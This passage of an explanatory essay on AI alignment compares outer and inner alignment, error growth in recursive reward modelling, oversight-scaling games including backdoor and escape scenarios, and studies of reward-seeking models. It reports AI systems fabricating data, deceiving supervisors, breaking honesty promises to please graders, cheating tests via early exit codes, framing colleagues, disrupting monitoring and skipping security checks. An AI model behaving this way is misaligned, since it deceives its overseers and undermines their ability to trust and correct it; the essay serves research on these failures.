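No column distinguishes bad scores alone from both faults together. To tell these cases apart, engineers would have to correct the scores, retrain, and then check whether A3 still aims for clear results in projects unlike those in training.

None of these tests can establish an inner failure under a stricter definition. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger describes inner alignment as the robustness problem that occurs when a model is itself an optimiser. The tests can show that A3's behaviour favours clear results, but finding out whether A3 searches for ways to get them would require examining its internal computation.

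### The answer depends on the model

If the tests point to bad scores, A3's failure is an outer one, but it is still unclear why the reward model gave high scores to fabricated papers. The reward model may have learned from wrong labels or generalised badly from correct ones. It may also be a steering grader, which chooses scores for their effect on A3, in which case an inner failure in the reward model caused the outer failure in A3.

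Hubinger's overview has the same overlap between outer and inner alignment. He counts optimisation inside the reward model among the factors of outer alignment, but puts his rule against such optimisation under inner alignment. He also warns that the perfectly trained models in his tree for recursive reward modelling could involve deceptive optimisation. An inner failure anywhere in the tree then becomes part of the question of outer alignment at the top of the tree.

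The same fault can be both outer and inner, because the terms describe its relation to a particular model. If A2 withholds an objection to serve an aim of its own, A2 has an inner failure. If the person then approves the paper and the reward model learns from that approval, A3 has an outer failure. In a sequence with three agents and three reward models, a report of an "outer failure" is incomplete unless it names the model. Without that, engineers might spend months improving the judgements at level 3 when the fault lies in how A2 generalised.

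### An inconsistent quiz

Shah's main evidence that people misuse the terms is a quiz he gave to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. The quiz describes an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. The system earns reward when human programmers accept a pull request, and in training they always judge correctly whether it is useful. After training, the system forces people to spend all day accepting useless pull requests. Most of the researchers called this an outer failure.

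The second scenario adds that the system knew it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick people into trusting it. Almost everyone called this an inner failure. Shah argues that if the second scenario is clearly an inner failure, the first must be inner or ambiguous, because the second is the same scenario with more information.

The answers could be consistent if the researchers considered deception unlikely until the second scenario mentioned it. One reader said they had reasoned roughly this way. Shah doubts that most did, because he expects people would consider deception fairly likely in the first scenario. He suspects that they called a failure outer when the description covered only the training process, and inner when it covered the model's reasoning. Almost every serious failure involves both the training process and the model's reasoning, so this test can't separate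 outer failures from inner ones. The quiz was small and informal, and Shah is much less confident that researchers are confused when they have time to think. People changed their minds quickly once they discussed it.

His more durable argument is that each way of sorting failures requires a choice that the terms don't settle. One way compares what the designers want with the objective they use to build the system, and then compares that objective with what the system does. In the quiz, the objective could be how useful a programmer judges the pull request to be, or the probability that a programmer clicks "accept". The same failure is inner if the objective is the programmer's judgment and outer if it is the probability of a click. The choice is easier for A3, because the objective is the output of a network that engineers can run. But a reader objects, and Shah agrees, that the network's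 score for a situation that never came up in training can't have influenced the model, so it is a poor basis for classifying the model's failures.

Looking only at actual training feedback avoids that problem, but then someone has to define good feedback. Suppose A3 wrote honest papers in training because honest data gave clear results, and later fabricated data. If good feedback means rewarding good papers and not rewarding bad ones, A3 received good feedback, and the fabrication is an inner failure. If good feedback means rewarding good papers only when A3 wrote them for the right reasons, the high scores for its honest papers were bad feedback, and the fabrication is an outer failure.

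Another reader defends the distinction between outer and inner failures for training in which reward depends only on external behaviour. A failure is then outer if one can point to a moment in training when the model was rewarded for unwanted behaviour. Both quiz scenarios are inner by this standard. Shah accepts that this definition is meaningful, but asks how many such moments it takes to make a failure outer. If 3 of 20,000 training papers contained invented values and scored highly, they might explain the later fabrication or have nothing to do with it. The distinction still has meaning, but this uncertainty is a good reason to measure the effect of the bad scores.

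Shah concludes that people should stop sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner, though he grants that a few cases, such as CoinRun, are clear. He would instead use the ideas behind the distinction to structure a plan in which engineers decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the model would still act badly.

### Definitions for different purposes

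Ngo is more willing to keep the terms, if people switch between definitions. After discussing behaviour and causes, he considers what the agent is trying to achieve. He defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the agent's estimates of those outcomes' value. A *final* goal keeps this correlation after controlling for other features, while an *instrumental* goal largely loses it. For example, A3 might value complete tables only because they make results clearer. Completeness is then an instrumental goal, and A3 would have little preference for a complete table over an incomplete one that is equally clear.

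Under this definition, misaligned goals are an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented them. An agent that has learned no goals, such as an A3 that fills in rows purely by habit, is neither aligned nor misaligned. The definition suits the long-term concern about capable agents better than the behavioural definitions do, but Ngo admits that it is less precise, and he says that researchers don't know exactly how such representations influence behaviour.

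Ngo also thinks the boundary can move as tools improve. He mentions speculative proposals for rewards that depend on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. If engineers could directly penalise A3's interest in clear results, failing to do so would count as an outer failure. Ngo sees this as an advantage because it turns a hidden problem into one that engineers can describe and correct.

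His last definition covers agents that keep learning while in use. If A3 stops fabricating soon after people penalise it, better rewards could have prevented the bad outcome, and the failure is outer. If thousands of penalties have no effect, the current rewards are not the main cause, and one has to ask whether better rewards earlier in training could have prevented the problem. Ngo doesn't say where the boundary lies between 10 updates and 100,000. He suggests it could depend on how quickly the agent can cause a catastrophe, an idea he takes from Paul Christiano.

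### When single mistakes are cheap

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) isolates most of the outer problem by assuming that no small number of decisions matters much. Under this assumption, people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The assumption rules out systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take resources out of human control.

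Under this assumption, engineers don't need to predict difficult situations. When the freezer breaks down, A3 makes up some values, people mark those papers down, and retraining corrects the behaviour. Retraining also corrects A3 if it learned to aim for clear results. A few bad papers appear before the correction, but by assumption they do little harm. Retraining doesn't help if the reward model scores fabricated papers highly, because each round rewards them again, so the outer question is the main one left.

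Christiano states the goal as a bound on how much value the system loses over T decisions, compared with an aligned system:

total loss ≤ C · ρ · k · √T

- ρ is the most that a single decision can matter.
- k is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions.
- C is a constant that doesn't depend on T.

The square root makes the average loss per decision shrink over time. After 10,000 decisions it is at most 0.01 · C · ρ · k, and after a million it is at most 0.001 · C · ρ · k.

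Christiano derives the bound by defining the value of a decision as the expected outcome if the system makes that decision now and behaves perfectly afterwards. The total loss is the sum of the gaps in value between the system's decisions and an aligned system's, with each mistake counted once. If the reward equals this value exactly, training directly targets those gaps. For convex problems, a class of well-behaved mathematical problems, the standard training algorithm keeps the sum of the gaps within a multiple of √T. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano expects similar behavior if the aligned model is easy enough to find by training. He has no proof of this.

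The delay could be a serious weakness for A3. If A3 writes 500 papers before experts discover the invented values, k is at least 500. A single paper could also do a lot of harm, for example if doctors change a treatment because of it. The agent that drove the trees in its environment extinct shows how a mistake can become permanent before correct feedback changes the behaviour.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes if people don't understand any of them. This is close to the problem that recursive reward modelling is supposed to solve. He considers outer and inner alignment useful for intuition but too unclear to serve as research problems. One reason is that a good objective has to cover questions people can't evaluate. Finding one therefore requires understanding how models generalise from the questions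 people can evaluate to those they can't, so a problem that sounds purely inner is also part of outer alignment.

### Rewards as tools

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the plan that the two terms suggest. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022), he describes the plan as finding an objective that captures what people want, training a model on it, and getting the model to care only about that objective. He argues that the first and last steps are extremely hard and that neither is necessary.

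In his account, reward is a tool for changing a network, and it needn't match the values the network is meant to end up with. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, because this helps the dog learn to stand. Similarly, a reward model could give early versions of A3 high scores just for listing missing samples, even in weak papers, if this helped A3 become honest about its data.

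Turner also objects to the aim of inner alignment. An agent that cares only about its scores has a reason to look for papers that the reward model overrates, so people have to build a reward model that a very capable agent can't fool. An A3 that cared about finding the truth would count as inner misaligned, because its goal would differ from its training objective, but it would be an improvement because it would have less reason to fabricate data.

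Turner's evidence that such a result is possible comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the reward signals in his brain. Turner infers that human values arose from learning that did not align people with their reward signals. He estimates that this evidence shifts the odds against the outer and inner framing by roughly a factor of two. Even this modest shift assumes that brains and artificial networks learn in similar enough ways.

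Turner thinks it makes little sense to debate schemes as complicated as recursive reward modelling while researchers can't say what would happen if they simply rewarded an AI whenever it made them smile. This is a fair complaint about the state of the theory, but it doesn't remove the practical problem that people can't judge some of the work they want to reward.

One reader accepts that rewards only shape a network but draws the opposite conclusion, that people have even less control over what a model learns and alignment is harder. Turner raises and concedes the objection that people control reward functions much better than they control learned values. Christiano, commenting on a draft, said that a reward only has to track human values in the situations the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ.

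A language model reportedly learned to write bare openers because its judge accepted them, which suggests another reply. Training increased the behaviour that earned reward, and this could have happened without the model pursuing reward for its own sake. Errors in a reward model can therefore do harm even if Turner is right that agents usually won't pursue it that way. His argument is more convincing as an objection to defining inner alignment as pursuit of a high score. Hubinger has conceded part of it. In a remark Turner quotes, he says the biggest mistake in the terminology is probably the assumption that a model can be aligned only by optimising an aligned objective.

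### What the distinction is still good for

The distinction is most useful for choosing a repair. If A3 fabricated data in training and the reward model approved, people need better judgements, which may require expert reviewers or a better A2. If the reward model was right about every training paper, buying more judgements of the same kind of paper will probably waste money. Instead, A3 needs more varied projects in training, or engineers need to change its network or how it learns. Shah lists this connection to repairs as one of the two main advantages of looking at actual training feedback, though he would drop the terms "outer" and "inner".

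The disputed cases may matter less in practice than in theory. For the broken freezer, engineers would add projects with ruined samples and make sure the reward model scores the resulting papers correctly, whether they called the failure outer or inner. A useful failure report would name the model at fault, the scores it gave or received, and the situations its training left out.

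## How evaluation errors pass from one level to the next

Suppose A2 reviews one of A3's papers and misses a faulty regression. The person trusts the review and approves the paper, the third reward model learns from this approval, and A3 writes more papers with the same fault. This can happen without any of the models having an aim of its own, since A2 may simply have made a mistake. If engineers later use A3 to help judge a fourth agent, A3 may overlook such regressions too, which would carry the mistake up a level. Even if every model is honest, the sequence is reliable only if such mistakes shrink from one level to the next, or at least grow slowly.

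### The induction argument

The argument by induction that Leike and colleagues hoped would cover the whole sequence needs three premises:

1. A1 is aligned, because a person can judge its work without help.
2. If A(k−1) is aligned, a person with its help can judge A(k)'s work well enough to produce an accurate reward model.
3. If the reward model is accurate, training on its scores produces an aligned A(k).

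We can grant the third premise by assuming that every agent actually tries to do what its reward model rewards. The second premise is harder to defend than it looks.

Induction carries exactly the same property from each step to the next. No trained agent is perfectly aligned, so the property has to be something like "wrong in at most 4% of cases". Suppose that a helper within this limit leads to an agent that is wrong in up to 6% of cases. That agent is the helper for the next step and may exceed the 4% limit, so the induction fails. The argument works only if there is some limit for which a helper within the limit always leads to an agent within the same limit. Leike and colleagues express this as a condition that error accumulation can be bounded.

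The second premise requires helpers that are skilled as well as aligned. A2 may do its best to review a paper and still not understand its statistical method. Helpers need more skill at each level because the work gets harder.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* concedes that recursive reward modelling won't scale indefinitely, but argues that it only has to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. This is easier to defend than the claim that the method works at every level, since a sequence of three or four levels can tolerate growing errors if they start small. In the paper's example of where the method would stop working, an AI system might predict biological processes in great detail without being able to explain its predictions. If it designed a drug, a person with an equally capable helper couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without human trials,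 which might miss slow side effects.

### A simple model of accumulating errors

A formula with invented numbers illustrates how errors could grow or settle. Let e(k) be the share of wrong verdicts at level k. Assume that the agent trained on those verdicts is wrong equally often when it becomes the helper at the next level. Then

e(k) = b + a · e(k−1)

- b is the rate of fresh errors, which the person would make even with a perfect helper.
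- a is the multiplier, which determines how strongly the helper's error rate affects the verdicts.

There is no helper at level 1, so e(1) = b. With b = 0.02, the error rates are:

| Level | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.264 |

If a is below 1, the error rate settles at b/(1 − a), which is 0.04 for a = 0.5 and b = 0.02. This gives the induction argument the tolerance it needs, because a helper that is wrong 4% of the time leads to verdicts that are wrong 4% of the time. If a is 1 or more, no such tolerance exists. With a = 1.5 and the same b, the error rate reaches about 26% by level 5 and would pass 100% at level 9, so the formula only makes sense while errors are fairly rare.

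The same arithmetic appears when an agent plans with a learned model of its environment and uses each prediction to make the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if each step has an error of at most ε and magnifies earlier errors by a factor L above 1, the error after H steps can grow roughly like ε · L^H / (L − 1). Many practical methods therefore keep chains of predictions short. By analogy, engineers should use no more levels than a task requires.

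A fresh error rate of 2% is probably optimistic for research papers. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* reports that reviewing committees at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Some of the disagreement is surely about taste, but a person working alone is unlikely to be much more reliable than a committee.

### What makes the multiplier larger or smaller

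If each verdict depends on a single answer from the helper, a can't exceed 1. Suppose the person's verdict is wrong with probability u when the helper is right and with probability v when the helper is wrong. If the helper is wrong with probability e, the verdict is wrong with probability u + (v − u) · e, so b is u and a is v − u. The value of a is 1 for a person who always copies the helper and 0 for one who ignores it.

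The multiplier a can exceed 1 when a verdict depends on many answers. Suppose A1 checks ten analyses for each verdict, and each mistake it makes has a 5% chance of making the verdict wrong. Then a is about 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. If the chance is 15%, a is about 1.5. Errors can therefore keep growing instead of settling if the person catches 85% of the helper's mistakes rather than 95%.

Training can raise the multiplier further, because an agent learns to produce work that its evaluators overrate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly revised an agent's instructions to improve its agreement with a judge. A bug had inverted a label, so the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as false alarms. The program therefore deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions. The agent's measured performance improved, but its work got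 worse. If this agent had been a helper, every verdict at the next level would have lacked a check on tax clauses.

Dividing the evaluation incompletely causes a more persistent kind of error. Suppose nobody checks whether A2's reviews notice missing data. This adds to the fresh errors at level 2, and A2 also never learns to look for missing data. When A2 later helps to judge A3's papers, nothing reminds the person to check for it, and further reviews from A2 won't reveal the gap. Leike and colleagues suggest that feedback on how to divide an evaluation could come from real-world results. For research papers, one could test how many approved findings other laboratories can replicate. This might take years, but it could expose an omission that everyone in the sequence shares.

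### Mistakes in common

Leike and colleagues also suggest reducing errors with ensembles, in which several agents do the same job. Suppose three helpers each miss 10% of faulty regressions, and the person follows the majority. The majority misses only 2.8% if the helpers' mistakes are independent, but still misses 10% if they all miss the same regressions.

The mistakes of language models are far from independent. To measure how much they overlap, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard formula:

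κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. κ is 0 when two such accurate models agree in this sense on 82% of questions, and 0.5 when they agree on 91%. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

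They then had nine language models judge other models' answers to hard questions in 14 fields, without access to the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

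If the helper and the agent in recursive reward modelling are copies of one model, as Leike and colleagues allow, the helper would tend to miss the same mistakes that the agent makes. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may get worse at higher levels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also finds that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture.

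However, agents needn't inherit every mistake in their training data. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Across the 12 model pairs that Goel and colleagues tested, the strong model gained more on tasks where it differed more from the weak one. This is some reason to hope for a low multiplier, and to choose a helper from a different model family than the agent.

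### Evidence from outside the sequence

A more dependable way to lower the multiplier is to check the helper's work against evidence that doesn't come from other models in the sequence. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* proposes that people evaluate each of the helper's tasks separately before they use its help on harder tasks. A chain of human judgements would then connect the highest level to the ground truth.

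Suppose the multiplier a is 1.5 and experts recheck half of the helper's answers at each level, correcting every mistake they find. This halves the multiplier to 0.75, and the error rate settles at 0.08 instead of growing. Experts can do this for A1, which checks single analyses. At level 6 they would probably need help, and if that help came from the same sequence, their corrections would no longer be independent of it.

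### The limit of the process

Hubinger compares recursive reward modelling with imitative amplification in the limit of perfect training, with unlimited data, model size and training time. In imitative amplification, M learns to give the answers that a person would give with M's help. In the limit, M would converge on what Paul Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", a huge tree of people answering questions. The person at the top, who has to decide whether a paper is sound, can pass a question about its regressions to someone else, who can pass smaller questions to others, and so on.

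HCH can make mistakes, since someone in the tree may misunderstand a question or divide it badly. It may also fail to solve problems that people can't break into parts, such as those that require a flash of insight. But every answer in the tree is one that a person would give. Hubinger hopes that choosing and instructing these people carefully could make the tree safe, if they do all the optimising.

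In the corresponding tree for recursive reward modelling, each person consults a model trained to maximise reward. Suppose that people in both trees slightly overrate papers with elaborate graphs. In HCH, this remains a slight bias in their answers, but in recursive reward modelling, a model trained to write papers would use whatever graphs best exploit the bias.

Hubinger finds it hard to say what this second tree would do. Nobody knows exactly what even a single instance of reward modelling tends towards, and the tree contains many. Even perfect training wouldn't determine the multiplier, because it would remove the agents' failures to learn but not the errors in what people reward.

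### People who know the helper's answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use advice from a fallible model. The researchers gave 192 people four questions each. The questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was correct for exactly three of each person's four.

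Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after consulting the model. They would have done better by always copying the model's original answers, which were 75% correct. When the model was wrong, they still moved towards its answer, but only about half as far as when it was right, measured in log odds.

These results allow a rough estimate of the multiplier for a single answer. Participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right in about 82% of the other cases. Their error rate was therefore about 0.18 when the model was right and 0.63 when it was wrong, so b is about 0.18 and a, the difference, is about 0.45. If every level worked like this, the error rate would settle at about 32%. So even with a multiplier below 1, the error rate can stay high if people make many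 new errors.

The estimate is crude. The questions that the model got wrong may have been harder for people too, which would make *a* look too large. But in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so nobody had to correct it, which would make *a* look too small.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate when the model was wrong. Showing people the best case against a helper's answer may therefore lower the multiplier.

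More research time may not help in the same way. In a second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online, some with research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even incorrect ones. Recchia and colleagues relate this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. People who expect the model to be right may not use online sources as independent evidence.

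Both models are now old, and a newer one would presumably make fewer mistakes. But Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier, more optimistic results suggests why the remaining mistakes may get harder to correct. In the earlier work, people with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone, probably in part because the people knew some things the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so at higher levels people have less knowledge they can use to catch the helper's mistakes.

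### Critics that help a judge

In the formula with a plan and its largest weakness, a helper finds the weakness and a person decides whether it is serious. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version of this arrangement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with language models in every role. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after hearing only the proposer.

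The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore gets a low score.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with critic, in percentage points |
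|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less when it had a critic. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts, compared with 16–31% with one. A helper can therefore raise the multiplier by leading the judge to do less of its own checking.

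Where debate did help, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. The judge gained most of the critic's accuracy, but it probably also inherited many of the critic's mistakes, which were mostly approvals of wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairings, critics reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider such approvals worse than wrongful rejections, because they teach the agent that faulty work is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds reward from good work. The error rate in the simple formula doesn't distinguish the two. A strict rule, such as rejecting every claim that the agent can't support, could produce more errors in total but make them less harmful to the next agent.

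The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the code tests, adding a second independent advocate instead of a critic did not close the gap. The conditions for success are plausible but not established, because there were only five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also chose tasks whose answers programs can check, so it is uncertain whether critics would help as much with research papers.

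### Several steps of oversight

Adding levels makes each step smaller, but every added level can also fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this trade-off with four games in which one model, the Guard, oversees a usually stronger one, the Houdini. In the first, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer, as in the party game Mafia. In the second, a judge tries to identify the right answer in a debate. In the third, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden backdoor. In the fourth, a role-played war game, a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping.

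Engels and colleagues rate the players by Elo. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten games out of eleven. Each model has a rating for its overall ability and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game.

To extend this to several steps, Engels and colleagues suppose that a Guard first oversees a slightly stronger Houdini. If the Guard succeeds, that Houdini becomes the Guard for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

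For example, suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that both game ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability. The last Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Steps | Guard succeeds at each step | Guard succeeds at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
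| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps are best here. But if the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, dividing the distance into two steps lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

Engels and colleagues use their measured ratings to calculate success rates at a gap of 400 general points, and get 51.7% for the debate game, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the war game. The rates are lower for larger gaps. In the debate game, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters, which favours oversight. In the backdoor game, more capable models improved more as Houdinis than as Guards. They produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect.

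These rates don't apply directly to honest mistakes, because a Houdini tries to defeat its overseer and an honest A3 doesn't try to hide its errors. The calculation also treats one failed step as the failure of the whole sequence. That seems right for an escaped system but too pessimistic for a missed regression, which a later level may still catch. The calculation is also too optimistic in assuming that a Houdini that loses one game becomes a trustworthy Guard for the next.

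### Training over many rounds

None of these experiments tested more than one level. Recchia and colleagues collected verdicts from participants, and Elasky and colleagues collected them from judges, but nobody trained an agent on those verdicts to help with evaluation at the next level. Engels and colleagues had models play single-step games and calculated the results for several steps.

Most evidence from many rounds of training comes from models that learn from their own judgements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them, as the first widely noted training loop that was truly recursive. Unlike in recursive reward modelling, no agent with a narrower job helps the judge, and there may be no person to correct its verdicts.

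Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite a finding that the scores used to accept updates can rise even as correctness by external standards falls. They add that if a system also revises its own evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what is measured rather than better performance. One would expect a high multiplier with no outside correction to produce rising scores and falling correctness.

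A decline over many rounds doesn't prove that the evaluation was wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes experiments by Lin, who trained models to write code in successive campaigns, with a reward based on real checks of the code. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, and penalties for moving away from earlier versions didn't prevent the collapse. To measure how far errors pass between levels, engineers would therefore need a comparison sequence of models trained with correct verdicts.

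A mistake can also outlast the faulty feedback that caused it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which an ordinary security check would reject. The first agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds with clean tasks. If agents in recursive reward modelling behave similarly, correcting A2's training data won't automatically repair A3, and engineers may have to retrain every agent above the level where the mistake began.

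## How outer and inner failures cause each other

Mistakes can pass up the sequence even when every agent tries to do what its reward model rewards, and they can also cause an agent to stop trying. Suppose the second reward model overrates certain reviews, which is an outer failure at level 2. Training then makes A2 write more of them, and A2 may learn a broader lesson than how to write such reviews. By the time it helps the person judge A3's papers, it may have an aim of its own, which is an inner failure, and mislead the person. The third reward model then learns from bad judgements, which causes an outer failure at level 3.

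### What a faulty reward can teach

Suppose the second reward model gives high scores to reviews that cite reporting guidelines, even when those guidelines don't exist. A2 starts to invent guidelines. It could have learned any of several things that would produce this behaviour.

The narrowest lesson A2 can learn is to cite guidelines. This clutters its reviews at level 3, but the person can look up a few of the guidelines, find that they don't exist and ignore the rest.

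A2 might instead learn to work out what its grader favours and supply that. This A2 stops inventing guidelines once it believes that graders check them, and looks for another weakness in the grading. Strictly speaking, this behaviour isn't an inner failure at level 2, because engineers trained A2 to get a high score. It becomes a problem at level 3, where the person wants accurate reviews and A2 writes whatever it expects a grader to like.

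A2 could also start misbehaving in ways that never earned reward, such as blaming A1 for its own errors. Wang and colleagues' survey suggests how this might happen. A model that exploits shortcuts can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then apply the same strategy to other tasks.

### Models that follow the grader

A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are swapped.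 The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

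| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Later versions also sided with the grader more often on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend varied from test to test. Behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. OpenAI found that during part of o3's capabilities training, models reasoned more about how tasks are graded or overseen.

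The o3 results don't show that faulty rewards were the cause, since correct rewards could also teach a model to pay attention to its grader. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b gives more direct evidence. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average in the unmodified model, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

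More varied training can help with ordinary goal misgeneralisation, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may fail when a model predicts its grader well. Such a model also scores highly in new environments, so training does not correct it. If engineers catch it misbehaving and penalise it, it may only learn what graders reward in that setting.

These findings weaken but don't refute Turner's case that agents usually won't pursue reward for its own sake. They show that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The distinction matters because a helper that seeks approval only as a means has no reason to please graders who can no longer affect it.

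Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately trained a model to pursue whatever reward models wrongly favour. They first taught a language model about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that it had been taught about but never trained to exploit. A network can therefore learn a general aim from particular exploits, but because this model was built to have that aim, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

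Agents have also shown an interest in the scorer outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers.

### Does cheating spread to other misbehaviour?

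Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outside researchers lacked access to those environments and to the models' weights, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion.

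The models trained on difficult programming problems and earned most of their reward for passing tests. The researchers left three ways to cheat, such as making the program exit early with a code that signals success. They told the models about these in one of two ways:

- *Prompt.* The instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them.
- *Documents.* Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the cheats. The instructions didn't mention them.

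With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most of the training settings. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. A configuration error caused some runs to combine the documents with the prompt, and all four models learned to cheat in those runs too.

Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues measured it with six tests, including one of whether the model would frame a colleague and another of whether it would disrupt monitoring. The results for the document runs that learned to cheat were:

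| Model and run | Average misbehaviour, all six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
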